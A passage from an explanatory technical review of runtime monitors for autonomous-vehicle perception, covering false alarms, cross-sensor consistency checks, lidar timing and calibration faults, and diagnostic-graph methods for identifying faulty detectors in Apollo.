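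Hoxha and colleagues also tested a stricter guarantee, which sets the margin by the worst moment in each scene. The monitor then certified no violations as safe, but the share of moments it certified as safe fell from 85 to 52 per cent for rule *s* and from 33 to 4 per cent for rule *τ*.

The test used bird's-eye views of 64 by 64 pixels that the researchers rendered from the data set, not camera footage, so the results do not show whether the monitor would notice a pedestrian whom a camera detector misses. The rules also describe the traffic situation rather than the detector's output, so an engineer would still have to compare the monitor's estimate with the object list to find a detector error.

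*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares camera images instead of checking named quantities such as distance. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures how close this list is to the list for a reference image, such as one of a robot gripping an object. Temporal operators then combine these comparisons. In a simple simulated navigation task, a threshold set by conformal prediction raised the share of real events that the monitor recognised from 83 to 93 per cent, but the share of its detections that were correct fell from 87 to 79 per cent. The other tests used simulated and real robot arms, and none used road traffic.

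### Too many alarms

Adding rules and tightening their thresholds can catch more errors, but it also causes more false alarms. Suppose a monitor applies one rule to 20 objects in each frame, at 10 frames a second, and one check in 10,000 produces a false alarm. That is 200 checks a second, so a false alarm occurs every 50 seconds on average. With five such rules, one occurs every 10 seconds. To limit a single rule to one false alarm in 10 hours of driving, the engineer would need to reduce its false alarms to one in 7.2 million checks.

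If the car asks the driver to take over at every alarm, the automation soon becomes useless. Salvi and colleagues warn about such frequent requests, and their comparison shows how easily a learned monitor can cause them.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by restricting a rule to the cases that matter, as PerceMon's edge condition does. Raising the confidence threshold also helps, but the rule then applies to fewer objects, and an object in fog may never reach the threshold. Vassilev and colleagues stress that the right threshold depends on the situation, and that a fast car needs a higher one than a warehouse robot.

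A threshold that works on test data may have a different false-alarm rate in use. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, describes a monitor whose threshold was meant to give a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent but gave 26.5 per cent. If the rate in the driving example rose by the same factor, the alarm would sound about every nine seconds instead of every 50.

A persistence filter suppresses brief alarms. *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds, which also works for driving. At 10 frames a second, for example, the filter could turn the alarm on when at least three of the last four frames break a rule, and off when at most one does. The gap between the thresholds prevents the alarm from switching on and off rapidly.

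How much such a filter helps depends on why the false alarms occur. Suppose it requires three bad frames in a row before raising an alarm. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 160 years of continuous driving. But a shadow that confuses a detector in one frame is usually still there in the next. If each false alarm has an even chance of continuing into the following frame, a quarter of them last for three frames, and the driver still gets one every 200 seconds. The filter also delays every real alarm by 0.2 seconds.

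Some rules do not work with such a filter. PerceMon's rule about confident objects is broken only in the frame where a lost object returns, so its alarms usually last one frame, and a filter that requires three in a row would suppress nearly all of them. The engineer could instead count alarms over a longer period, for example three for the same object within two seconds, but then the filter, like the rule, would depend on the tracker to recognise the same object across frames.

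## Why can each module pass its checks while the whole is wrong?

Several modules can each produce an output that is acceptable by itself, even though the outputs cannot all be true of the same road. In 2020 Antonante and colleagues criticised earlier monitors for overlooking such errors. They wrote that a monitor traditionally verifies properties of a module's inputs and outputs "on the module alone", and named TQTL and model assertions as examples. In a pipeline of several modules, a monitor can also check whether the modules' outputs are compatible.

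For example, a car's GPS receiver might report coordinates that the map shows as water. The coordinates are valid and may follow smoothly from the previous ones, and the map is correct, so neither would fail a check of its own. The monitor detects the error when it looks up the coordinates on the map.

### Separate checks accept every combination

Suppose that the camera detector and the radar detector can each report the lane ahead as "clear" or "blocked". Both reports are sometimes correct, so a check that raises no false alarms has to accept both from each detector. Two such checks then pass all four combinations:

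| Camera detector | Radar detector | Can both be right? | Camera check | Radar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | yes | pass | pass |
| blocked | blocked | yes | pass | pass |
| clear | blocked | no | pass | pass |
| blocked | clear | no | pass | pass |

Let A be the set of outputs that the first check accepts and B the set that the second accepts. Together, the checks accept every pair (a, b) with a in A and b in B. A pair is correct if its two outputs can be true together. If the checks accept two correct pairs, (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), they must also accept (a₁, b₂), even if a₁ and b₂ cannot both be true.

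Stricter rules for each module do not solve this. Separate checks on each module can reject the combination of "clear" from the camera and "blocked" from the radar only by always rejecting one of the two reports. The monitor would then raise an alarm every time the camera reports a clear road, or every time the radar reports an obstacle. Rules about how a module's output changes over time do not help either, because the same argument applies to whole recordings as to single frames.

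### The camera reports an empty road

The example car is driving at 15 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle. The radar detector reports the obstacle at 40 metres, then at 38.5 and 37 metres in the next two frames, and gives its closing speed as 15 metres a second. At 10 frames a second, the change in distance matches that speed. The camera detector reports an empty road in every frame, so its output contains no objects for the rules about persistence, class or box size to check. Both modules pass their checks, although one of them must be wrong.

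Antonante and colleagues produced this fault in their 2022 simulator tests with Apollo. As the car approached a deer crossing the road, the radar detected the deer, but the camera and lidar detectors did not. A majority vote among the three detectors would have removed the deer from the list.

### The lidar data are a tenth of a second old

Now the car approaches a parked van at 15 metres a second, and each lidar scan describes the scene 0.1 seconds earlier than its time stamp claims:

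| Time stamp | Distance from the camera detector | Distance from the lidar detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 30.0 m | 31.5 m |
| 0.1 s | 28.5 m | 30.0 m |
| 0.2 s | 27.0 m | 28.5 m |
| 0.3 s | 25.5 m | 27.0 m |

Both distances shrink by 1.5 metres per frame, so any rule about smooth movement gives the same result for both. Yet the two positions always differ by 1.5 metres, and at 30 metres a second they would differ by 3 metres.

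A comparison between the modules does not always catch this. The position test that Antonante and colleagues used on Apollo flags a fault when the positions differ by 2.5 metres or more, so it detects a delay of 0.1 seconds only if the car's speed relative to the object is at least 25 metres a second (90 km/h). The delay produces no difference for a car ahead travelling at the same speed, but it produces a difference of three metres for an oncoming car if that car and the example car are each doing 15 metres a second.

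If the time stamps were right, the software could correct for the delay by moving each object forward along its path. But fusion software often relies on time stamps alone. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used procedure that pairs each camera image with the lidar scan that has the nearest time stamp, without checking their contents. The software accepts the pair if the gap is within a tolerance, which was 0.1 seconds in the paper's test network. The computers in that network stamped data when they sent them, so a lidar computer that held each scan for 0.1 seconds would stamp it 0.1 seconds too late. The reported gap between scan and image could then be zero.

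Checking the frame rate would not expose the delay either, because a constant delay leaves the frame rate unchanged. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' logic can take timing into account, as in their Requirement 4, which excuses a sudden loss of confidence if the frame rate drops below 10 frames a second.

Milder mismatches are normal in real recordings. A spinning lidar measures different directions at different moments, so no single time stamp fits every object in a scan. In *CATS-V2V* (2025), a data set recorded by cooperating vehicles, pairing lidar and camera data by time stamp gave an average overlap of 0.37. Matching the times separately for each object raised it to 0.46, which is still low, so timing explains only part of the mismatch.

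### How much accuracy one late frame costs

Shahriar and colleagues measured the effect of delay on two networks that combine camera and lidar data, MVXNet and BEVFusion. They used recordings with labels, replaced the current lidar scan with an earlier one and left the networks unchanged. The table shows the mAP scores:

| Network and recordings | Objects | No delay | Lidar one frame late | Loss |
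|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, KITTI | cars | 84.1 | 9.7 | 88.5% |
| MVXNet, KITTI | pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 | 60.9% |
| MVXNet, KITTI | cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 | 55.1% |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | cars | 88.8 | 30.5 | 65.6% |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 | 35.1% |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | motorcycles | 75.9 | 46.6 | 38.6% |

KITTI's lidar makes about 10 scans a second, so one frame lasts about 0.1 seconds, as in the worked example. On nuScenes, one frame could mean the time between lidar scans (0.05 seconds) or between labelled moments (0.5 seconds), so the nuScenes figures are harder to interpret.

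The score counts a badly misplaced box as an error, just as it does a missing one, so a loss of 88.5 per cent does not mean that MVXNet stopped detecting nearly nine cars in ten. If a car 4.5 metres long appears 1.5 metres too far back, its box shares three metres with the true position, out of six metres that the two cover together. The overlap is 0.5, which is borderline under the common rule for a correct detection and a miss under any stricter one. In one of the researchers' examples, delayed lidar data shift some boxes towards the objects' past positions and remove others. A car that appears 1.5 metres out of place is usually less dangerous than one that does not appear at all.

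Delaying the camera instead had almost no effect on MVXNet and lowered BEVFusion's score for cars by 7.4 per cent. A third network, which tracks cars, depended more on the camera. Its tracking accuracy fell by 73 per cent when the camera was three frames late, but by only 1.4 per cent when the camera and lidar were both five frames late. So the mismatch between the two streams harmed the tracker far more than the delay itself.

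BEVFusion's score for cars, by contrast, fell by 89 per cent when both sensors were one frame late, more than when only the lidar was late. Comparing the two sensors would not reveal this shared delay, because old camera data agree with equally old lidar data. The monitor would need a reliable clock or another source of data, such as the car's own motion sensors, to detect it.

The researchers also fed outdated lidar scans to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. In one run the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They have not tested these delays on a real car. *Timealign* (2024) describes a detector that makes fusion less sensitive to lag by predicting the current lidar features from past ones before combining them with the camera's.

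### Fusion pairs the wrong detections

Two detectors can also be right about everything and still produce a wrong result when the fusion module combines their lists. Suppose that fusion takes each object's class from the camera and its position from the lidar. There are two people ahead, and both detectors find both of them, but fusion pairs the camera's cyclist with the lidar's pedestrian and the other way round:

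| Position from the lidar detector | Correct class from the camera detector | Class in the fused list |
|---|---|---|
| 14.2 m ahead, 2.0 m right | cyclist | pedestrian |
| 17.5 m ahead, 4.4 m right | pedestrian | cyclist |

The fused list has the right number of people in the right places. If fusion repeats the mistake in every frame, their classes never change. But the prediction module then predicts that the cyclist will move at walking speed. Antonante and colleagues call this failure "misassociation", the only failure mode they assign to Apollo's fusion module.

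A sensor that has moved can cause this mix-up. Combining the data requires each sensor's calibration, including its exact position and direction on the car. Seen from the car, the cyclist is 8 degrees to the right and the pedestrian is 14. If a bump turns the camera 6 degrees to the left, the cyclist appears at 14 degrees, where the lidar detects the pedestrian.

Smaller calibration errors act like a delay. A lidar that is misaligned by 3 degrees shifts the measured position of an object 30 metres away by about 1.6 metres. The error rotates the whole scene by the same angle, so objects keep their sizes, their distances from one another and their smooth movement.

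### Faulty sensors in a complete driving system

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how such faults affect driving. Their method, FADE, injects 16 types of camera fault and eight types of lidar fault into Apollo in a simulator. They generated 100 traffic scenarios for each fault and repeated the experiment 10 times.

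In each scenario they compared a run with the fault to a run without it. They checked whether the car collided, blocked other road users, sped, ran a red light, or failed to reach its destination. They counted a violation only if the fault-free run had none, which excludes mistakes Apollo would have made anyway.

Each fault has adjustable settings, such as the angle of a tilted lidar. A genetic algorithm searched for harmful ones by keeping and recombining the settings that brought the car closest to a collision or farthest from its fault-free path. These are some of the average numbers of violations:

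| Fault | In the camera | In the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned | 0.6 | 95 |
| Sensor displaced | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Lens broken | 34.2 | – |
| Lens partly covered | 25.8 | – |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | – |
| Some laser beams lost | – | 60.8 |
| Electromagnetic interference | – | 87.4 |

Misalignment was almost harmless in the camera, but the same kind of error in the lidar nearly always caused harm. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo takes distances mainly from the lidar and uses the camera more to classify objects, so fusion can correct a misaligned camera with lidar data but has no equally good source for correcting the lidar.

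The numbers do not measure how often a tilted lidar would cause a violation on an ordinary drive, because the algorithm searched for harmful settings. The violations also vary in severity, from a collision to a car that fails to arrive. To test whether the results hold in real driving, the researchers used a real car running Apollo, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. In each of five rounds, they repeated a different set of 10 simulated violations for each of several faults. On average, 82 per cent of the violations recurred with a turned lidar, 80 per cent with a displaced one and 60 per cent with a partly covered lens.

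FADE measures how the car drives, so it does not show how many of these faults a monitor would miss. Lost laser beams thin out the point cloud, which a check on the lidar alone could detect. A turned or displaced lidar better illustrates Antonante and colleagues' argument, since its output can look normal until the monitor compares it with another source. Even a comparison may fail when one cause affects both sensors. Strong light can overexpose the camera and saturate the lidar at once, and Tian and colleagues found that this combination greatly increased the number of violations.

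### What a rule on the fused list can catch

Separate checks can still catch some impossible combinations of detector outputs. The fused list depends on both detectors, so a rule that reads only this list can reject such a combination if it affects the list in a way the rule can detect.

With late lidar data and a speed of 30 metres a second, the two detectors place the parked van three metres apart. If fusion treats the two detections as different objects, the fused list contains two vans. Each is five metres long, so their boxes overlap by two metres. Solid objects can't overlap, so this error is easy to check for. At 15 metres a second, the detections are only 1.5 metres apart, and fusion may merge them into one van and average their positions. The van's position is then wrong by 0.75 metres, but its entry in the list looks normal.

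Rules may also catch the swapped cyclist and pedestrian. Their boxes come from the lidar, so the fused list contains a pedestrian 1.8 metres long, which a rule about size would flag. If the swap starts while the tracker is already following both people, their classes change, which breaks the rule against class changes. Neither rule would help if fusion swapped the radar speeds of two cars of similar size, but a rule that compares each car's reported speed with the change in its position could.

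An obstacle that only the radar reports may leave no trace in the fused object list. If fusion includes it in some frames and drops it in others, the object flickers, and a flicker assertion can catch it. If fusion always drops objects that only one sensor reports, the fused list is the same as on an empty road, so no rule that checks only that list can tell the two situations apart.

### Rules that read two modules

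The criticism by Antonante and colleagues applies more to many of the published rules than to the languages they are written in. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that separate modules detect, track and classify objects, so their rule that an object must keep its class already combines a track identity from one module with a class from another.

A formula can also compare two sources openly, as the "agree" assertion does. For example, the sanity check that every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point could look like this in STPL, with p for the set of measured points:

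```
□ ∀Id. ∃ˢ( σ(Id) ⊓ p )
```

If the boxes come from the camera detector, this formula compares two sources, so it would catch a ghost object where the lidar measured nothing. Whether it catches the late lidar data depends on the object's size. The points from the near side of the parked van appear 1.5 metres too far away, but the van is five metres long, so they still fall inside its box and the formula misses the error. A pedestrian's box is only 0.6 metres deep, so the points fall behind it and violate the formula.

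The formula starts from the boxes, so it cannot reveal an object for which the camera detector has no box. A rule for that case has to start from the radar. An engineer could merge the radar and camera lists into one and give each object an extra attribute S for its source:

```
□ ∀Id1. ( S(Id1) = radar
      ⇒ ∃Id2. ( S(Id2) = camera ∧ dist(Id1, Id2) < 2.5 ) )
```

Under this rule, every object that the radar reports must have a camera object within 2.5 metres. On the road with the unseen obstacle, the radar reports the obstacle but there is no camera object within that distance, so the monitor raises an alarm in the first frame. The rule uses the same operators as the rules for a single module, but the monitor now receives the radar list as well. A usable version would cover only the area that both sensors can see.

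The car's design determines whether a monitor can receive such a list. Apollo's detectors produce separate lists before fusion, and a tool such as PerceMon could in principle subscribe to several of them. MVXNet, BEVFusion and Waymo's fusion encoder combine sensor data inside the network, so a monitor can compare camera and lidar only if the car also runs a separate detector.

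## How do checks between modules find the one at fault?

If the radar reports an obstacle and the camera detector reports an empty road, comparing the two shows that one is wrong, but not which one. Comparing each with the lidar may identify the faulty one. Antonante and colleagues built a monitor for Apollo on this principle. It runs many comparisons at once, then searches for the faults that best explain the results.

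### Tests and their scopes

Antonante and colleagues call each check a diagnostic test. A test returns "pass" or "fail", and its scope is the set of failure modes it checks for. One of their tests, for example, counts the objects in the camera's list and in the lidar's list and fails if the numbers differ. Its scope contains two failure modes, a missed or ghost object in the camera's list and the same error in the lidar's list. The results of all the tests at one moment form the syndrome.

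A diagnostic graph records which tests check for which failure modes. It has one point for each failure mode and one for each test, and lines connect each test to the failure modes in its scope. For three detectors with one failure mode each, and a test for every pair, the graph has these lines:

| Test | Camera list wrong | Lidar list wrong | Radar list wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera against lidar | line | line | |
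| Camera against radar | line | | line |
| Lidar against radar | | line | line |

The graph also contains facts that hold regardless of the test results. In the Apollo graph, a wrong output always means that the module that produced it is failing. All the tests there compare outputs, so the monitor needs this fact to infer that a module is failing. Engineers can add other facts, for example that two failure modes of a module never occur together.

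### Three kinds of test

How much a result reveals depends on how the test behaves when something in its scope is wrong. Antonante and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test. For a test that compares two outputs, they work like this:

| What is wrong | OR | Weak-OR | Weaker-OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither output | pass | pass | pass |
| One output | fail | fail | pass or fail |
| Both outputs | fail | pass or fail | pass or fail |

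If an OR test passes, both outputs are right. Few real comparisons are that reliable. Two classifiers trained on similar data may both label a cyclist a pedestrian, so their labels agree although both are wrong. The Weak-OR definition allows for this case by letting the test miss a fault, but only if everything in its scope is wrong. A Weaker-OR test may miss any fault, so a pass proves nothing, but a failure still means that at least one output is wrong.

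The test that counts objects can behave like a Weaker-OR test. If the camera detector misses a pedestrian and reports a ghost object somewhere else, its list is still as long as the lidar's correct list, so the test passes. Comparing positions has a similar weakness. Suppose a position error above 2.5 metres counts as a fault. If the camera detector places a van 3 metres too far away and the lidar detector places it 1 metre too far away, only the camera detector is at fault, but the two positions differ by just 2 metres, so the test passes.

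The position test can also fail when neither output counts as faulty. If one detector places the van 1.5 metres too far away and the other 1.5 metres too near, their positions differ by 3 metres. None of the three definitions allows for such a false alarm.

### The smallest explanation

To turn a syndrome into a diagnosis, the monitor looks for the smallest set of faults that could have produced it. Let f₁ be 1 if the first failure mode is occurring and 0 if it is not, and so on up to the last one, f_N. For Weaker-OR tests, the search then looks like this:

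```
minimise     f1 + f2 + ... + fN
such that    every failed test has at least one 1 in its scope, and
             every module with a wrong output is marked as failing
```

These conditions leave out tests that passed, because a pass from a Weaker-OR test proves nothing. Problems of this type can take extremely long to solve for large systems, but standard optimisation software solved the one for Apollo in about 3 milliseconds.

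Suppose there are three road users ahead, all of them in view of the camera, the lidar and the radar. The monitor compares the number of objects in each pair of lists:

| Situation | Objects in the camera, lidar and radar lists | Camera against lidar | Camera against radar | Lidar against radar | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 3, 3, 3 | pass | pass | pass | no fault |
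| Camera misses one | 2, 3, 3 | fail | fail | pass | camera |
| Camera and lidar miss the same one | 2, 2, 3 | pass | fail | fail | radar (wrong) |
| All three miss the same one | 2, 2, 2 | pass | pass | pass | no fault (wrong) |
| Camera misses one, lidar adds a ghost | 2, 4, 3 | fail | fail | fail | any two of the three |

If only the camera detector misses someone, its comparisons with the lidar and the radar both fail, while the comparison between the lidar and the radar passes. Either a camera fault or simultaneous faults in the lidar and the radar would explain this. The search returns the explanation with the fewest faults, which is correctly the camera fault.

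If there are three road users and the camera and lidar detectors both miss the same pedestrian, their lists agree and both comparisons with the radar fail. The explanation with the fewest faults is then a radar fault, although the radar is the only detector that is right. A better search over the same results would not help, because the syndrome would be identical if there were only two road users and the radar reported a ghost object. In both cases, the lists contain 2, 2 and 3 objects.

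Such shared misses are common, as Cao and colleagues' comparison of a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes showed.

Comparing the fused list as well can reinforce the wrong diagnosis. If fusion drops the pedestrian because only the radar reports her, three lists disagree with the radar's, and blaming the radar still requires assuming the fewest faults. Networks that fuse camera and radar data are also a poor check on the camera because they depend heavily on camera features, as Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*.

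### How many faults the tests can identify

Diagnosability, written κ, is the largest number of simultaneous faults that the tests can always identify correctly. It is limited because two different sets of faults can produce the same syndrome (the pattern of test results). When they do, no monitor can reliably tell from the results which set occurred.

For Weak-OR tests that each compare two outputs, an engineer can work out κ from the graph alone. Antonante and colleagues take the method from research of the 1960s and 1970s on computers with several processors. With N failure modes, the tests can identify any κ faults if three conditions hold:

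- κ is no larger than (N − 1) / 2.
- Every failure mode is in the scope of at least κ tests.
- For every whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, every group of N − 2κ + q failure modes shares tests with more than q failure modes outside the group.

The limit of (N − 1) / 2 means most outputs have to be right. The condition about groups ensures that every part of the graph has enough connections to the rest.

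With three detectors, N is 3, so κ can be at most 1. Each failure mode is in the scope of two tests, which is more than enough for κ = 1. The only value of q is then 0, so each group contains 3 − 2 + 0 = 1 failure mode. Each failure mode shares tests with two others, which is more than q. The three comparisons can therefore identify any single fault but not every pair of faults, which is why the shared miss leads to the wrong diagnosis.

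With two detectors, (N − 1) / 2 is 0.5, so a comparison cannot identify even one fault. A fourth detector raises the limit to 1.5, which still allows only one. To guarantee that it can identify two simultaneous faults, a car needs five detectors that report the same objects.

Finding the faulty module doesn't always require comparing every pair of modules. Without the lidar-radar test, a camera fault makes both the camera-lidar and camera-radar tests fail, while a lidar fault makes only the first fail and a radar fault only the second. Antonante and colleagues suggest starting with a small set of tests that covers the most failure modes and adding another test only if it increases diagnosability. This saves computation and avoids false alarms from unreliable tests.

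The guarantee disappears with Weaker-OR tests. A single fault may then leave every test on "pass", so κ is 0.

### Tests that are sometimes wrong

The probabilistic version of the monitor allows for missed faults and false alarms. For each failure mode in its scope, a test has a detection probability, which applies if the fault is present, and a false-alarm probability, which applies if it is absent. To get the probability that the test passes, subtract the applicable probability from 1 for each failure mode and multiply the results. With made-up values of 0.9 for detection and 0.02 for false alarms, a test of two correct outputs passes with a probability of 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96, and a test with one wrong output passes with a probability of 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. The monitor combines these probabilities with how often each fault occurs and looks for the most probable combination of faults. Antonante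 and colleagues learn the probabilities from labelled examples. The formula handles shared misses badly. It gives a test of two wrong outputs a probability of only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of passing, but two detectors that miss the same pedestrian usually agree and so pass the test.

### A rule about one module can be a test

The tests in a diagnostic graph do not have to compare modules. Antonante and colleagues give the example of the five-frame cyclist rule, written in TQTL. The monitor can treat this rule as a test over several frames that fails when the detector breaks the rule. The test's scope would contain the detector's failure modes, and the tracker's too if the rule relies on track identities.

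Such tests can correct the wrong diagnosis in the example with three detectors. Suppose the camera and lidar detectors both reported the pedestrian earlier and have just lost her. A rule that objects must not vanish then fails for each list. Each of these tests has only one failure mode in its scope, so the search has to mark both the camera and the lidar as faulty. These two faults also explain the failed comparisons with the radar, so the smallest explanation is now correct.

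If only the camera detector had reported her before, the search would have to mark the camera as faulty, but either the lidar or the radar could be the second fault. If neither detector had ever reported her, neither would break the rule, and the search would still return the radar. Rules about single modules therefore help with errors that begin after a module has reported an object, and much less with errors present from the start.

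Model assertions could serve as tests in the same way. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use severity scores to judge how serious an identified fault is, for instance by taking the highest score, but they have not tried this.

### Eighteen comparisons in Apollo

To test the approach, Antonante and colleagues ran version 7 of Apollo in LGSVL, an open-source driving simulator. The simulated car had a lidar, a front radar and a front camera for detecting obstacles. They monitored four modules, the three detectors and the fusion module. Each module produced a list of objects, which makes six pairs of lists. Each pair had one test for missed and ghost objects, one for positions and one for classes, for a total of 18 tests.

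The tests considered only objects that both sensors could see and that were within 5 metres of a drivable lane. To check positions and classes, the software paired the objects in the two lists so that the distances between partners were as small as possible, then compared the objects in each pair.

The researchers designed 10 scenarios to be difficult for Apollo. In one, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck. In others, an overturned truck blocks the lane, a cyclist crosses in front of the car at a junction, or two turkeys walk into the road. They also varied the weather and the time of day. They ran the tests every 0.3 seconds and collected 1,650 samples, or about eight minutes of simulated driving. They used 1,320 samples for training, 165 for validation and 165 for the final test. The simulator's ground truth showed which faults were present.

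Two simpler methods served as baselines for the probabilistic monitor and the search for the smallest set. One marks everything in the scope of a failed test as faulty. The other ranks the sources from most to least reliable (radar, fusion, lidar, camera) and marks only the less reliable source in each failed test, so it always marks the camera when the camera and the radar disagree.

Each sample has 16 entries, 12 for the outputs and four for the modules. This table gives the percentage of entries that each method got right:

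| Method | All entries | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable faults | 93.3 | 96.7 | 83.0 |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1 | 93.7 | 83.2 |
| Less reliable source | 92.4 | 94.6 | 85.6 |
| Everything in scope | 84.8 | 89.1 | 72.1 |

The probabilistic monitor was the most accurate overall, but it beat the reliability ranking by only 24 entries out of 2,640. The ranking was better at identifying the failing module, which is what a designer or an accident investigator most wants to know.

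The ranking also handles some shared misses correctly. If the camera and lidar detectors both miss a pedestrian that the radar reports, the ranking marks the camera and lidar as faulty, whereas the search for the smallest set would mark the radar. But the ranking also wrongly marks the camera and lidar whenever the radar reports a ghost object.

These accuracies look high partly because most outputs were correct. The published figures imply that only 146 of the 1,980 output entries in the test samples were faults, so a monitor that never reported a fault would have been correct for 92.6 per cent of the entries. The probabilistic monitor's precision and recall for outputs, 85 and 67 per cent, are more informative. They mean that it identified 98 of the 146 faults, missed 48, and reported 17 that did not exist.

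### Detecting a fault is easier

Detection only requires the monitor to decide whether anything is wrong. The simple methods (the search for the smallest set and both baselines) were right in 89.1 per cent of the samples, compared with 76.7 per cent for the probabilistic monitor. The simple methods report a fault as soon as any test fails, while the probabilistic monitor may treat a failed test as a false alarm.

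Most of this gap, however, comes from how the score combines outputs and modules. The 76.7 figure is the average of 88.5 per cent for detecting wrong outputs and 64.8 per cent for detecting failing modules. On outputs alone, the probabilistic monitor trailed the others by one sample out of 165. In the ground truth for this experiment, a module fails exactly when its output is wrong, so the monitor's verdicts on modules often contradicted its verdicts on outputs.

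A car could use both methods, treating any failed test as the first warning and then using the probabilistic monitor to estimate where the fault is. The monitor took 0.8 milliseconds per sample, so computing time is not an obstacle.

All four methods use the same 18 comparisons, so the experiment shows which way of interpreting them works best. The baselines did not include a monitor that checks each module separately, so it is unknown how many more faults the comparisons reveal than PerceMon's rules or a flicker assertion would have on the same drives.

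### Adding checks between frames

Antonante and colleagues also joined two consecutive moments into one larger graph and added tests that compare them. For example, one test compares a detector's current list of objects with its previous list, after moving each object by the distance it should have travelled between the two. If the detector doesn't report an object's speed, the test uses the average speed for the object's class and a different position threshold.

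In theory, joining graphs like this can never reduce diagnosability, because the monitor keeps all its old tests. In practice the results were mixed. The table gives the percentage accuracy without and with the added checks:

| Method | Identification: without | Identification: with | Detection: without | Detection: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable faults | 93.3 | 93.6 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
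| Smallest set of faults | 91.1 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 93.3 |
| Less reliable source | 92.4 | 90.2 | 89.1 | 85.3 |
| Everything in scope | 84.8 | 83.9 | 89.1 | 85.3 |

The added checks improved the probabilistic monitor slightly at identification and more clearly at detection. They made both baselines worse, probably because each extra test can raise a false alarm and the baselines treat every failed test as proof of a fault. The best method made fewer false reports about outputs, and its precision rose from about 90 to 97 per cent. The two experiments used different test samples, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

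### What the guarantees cover

For Apollo's 18 tests, κ is 5 if they behave like OR tests, 3 if like Weak-OR tests and 0 if like Weaker-OR tests. These numbers count entries in the list of 16, not detectors. A camera detector that misses a pedestrian accounts for two entries, one for its wrong output and one for the failing module itself. Two such detectors account for at least four. A κ of 3 therefore covers one faulty detector but not two, as in the example with three sensors, and a κ of 5 covers two.

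The researchers assumed Weaker-OR tests when they searched for the smallest set of faults in Apollo, so none of these guarantees applied to that monitor. They checked the theory on an artificial graph with 10 failure modes, Weak-OR tests and a κ of 4. The search made no mistakes with fewer than four faults.

A statistical guarantee is available for all the methods, including the probabilistic one. With N entries per sample and n test samples, the true average number of wrong entries is, with probability 1 − δ, no higher than

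```
measured average + N × √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )
```

For 16 entries, 165 samples and a probability of 95 per cent (δ = 0.05), the added margin is 1.7. The probabilistic monitor got about 1.1 entries wrong per sample, so its true average should be below about 2.8. But the formula assumes independent samples from the same kind of driving the car will meet later. Samples taken 0.3 seconds apart in one scenario are not independent, and the 10 scenarios were designed to cause trouble, so they do not resemble ordinary traffic.

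### The deer

Antonante and colleagues then tried the probabilistic monitor on the scenario with the deer, which was not in its training data. The results changed as the car approached:

| Deer in view of | Detectors that report it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| camera and radar | radar | the test between camera and radar fails: alarm |
| camera and lidar | none | the lists agree: no alarm |
| radar again | radar | the test fails again: alarm |

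The first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision and correctly identified that the camera's list was missing an object. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second (30 km/h) before the collision and could brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needed 1.4 seconds and about six metres to stop.

The monitor must have picked the camera over the radar using its comparisons with the fused list, the error rates it had learned, or both.

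The alarm stopped when the deer left the radar's field of view. The deer was now in view of the camera and the lidar, but both detectors missed it, so their lists agreed. This is the shared miss from the three-sensor example, without a third detector to contradict it. The monitor dropped an obstacle that it had strong evidence for a moment earlier. Antonante and colleagues suggest improving the test to account for objects that are outside the field of view but probably still there. A car that resumed its speed whenever the alarm stopped would lose much of the benefit of the early warning.

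The researchers repeated the scenario 10 times in different light and weather. On average, the alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision, when the car would have needed 1.03 seconds to stop. The monitor raised no false alarms and got 15 out of 16 entries right (93.75 per cent). The researchers measured only how much time the alarm would have given the car, since they did not investigate how the car should respond.

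### Where the labelled faults come from

The probabilistic monitor has to learn from examples of faults, which are rare in ordinary driving. Antonante and colleagues recommend a training set with roughly equal numbers of faulty and normal samples. They suggest collecting recordings of situations where a safety driver had to take over, or using a simulator to search for situations where perception fails. Another source is a slower perception system that processes recordings afterwards and can use later frames to work out what was really there.

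Training can also compensate for some mistakes in the graph. If an engineer connects a test to a failure mode the test cannot detect, the monitor can learn to ignore the connection. Training cannot add a missing connection, so Antonante and colleagues advise engineers to include a connection when in doubt.

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of faults in cameras, lidars and radars, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) report that suitable data are still scarce. Public recordings of difficult conditions mostly show bad weather and underrepresent hardware, calibration and software faults. The researchers have released a toolkit with 94 routines that add such faults to existing recordings at four levels of severity and label every affected frame. The altered recordings could be used to train and compare monitors, although the faults are artificial.

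Possenti and colleagues also stress that fusion does not replace diagnosis, because a fusion network may produce a good result despite a dirty camera without showing that the camera is dirty. They describe an alternative by Jin and colleagues, which treats the radar as free of faults and uses it as a reference for finding faults in the camera and lidar. This avoids the wrong diagnosis in a shared miss, but only as long as the radar is right.

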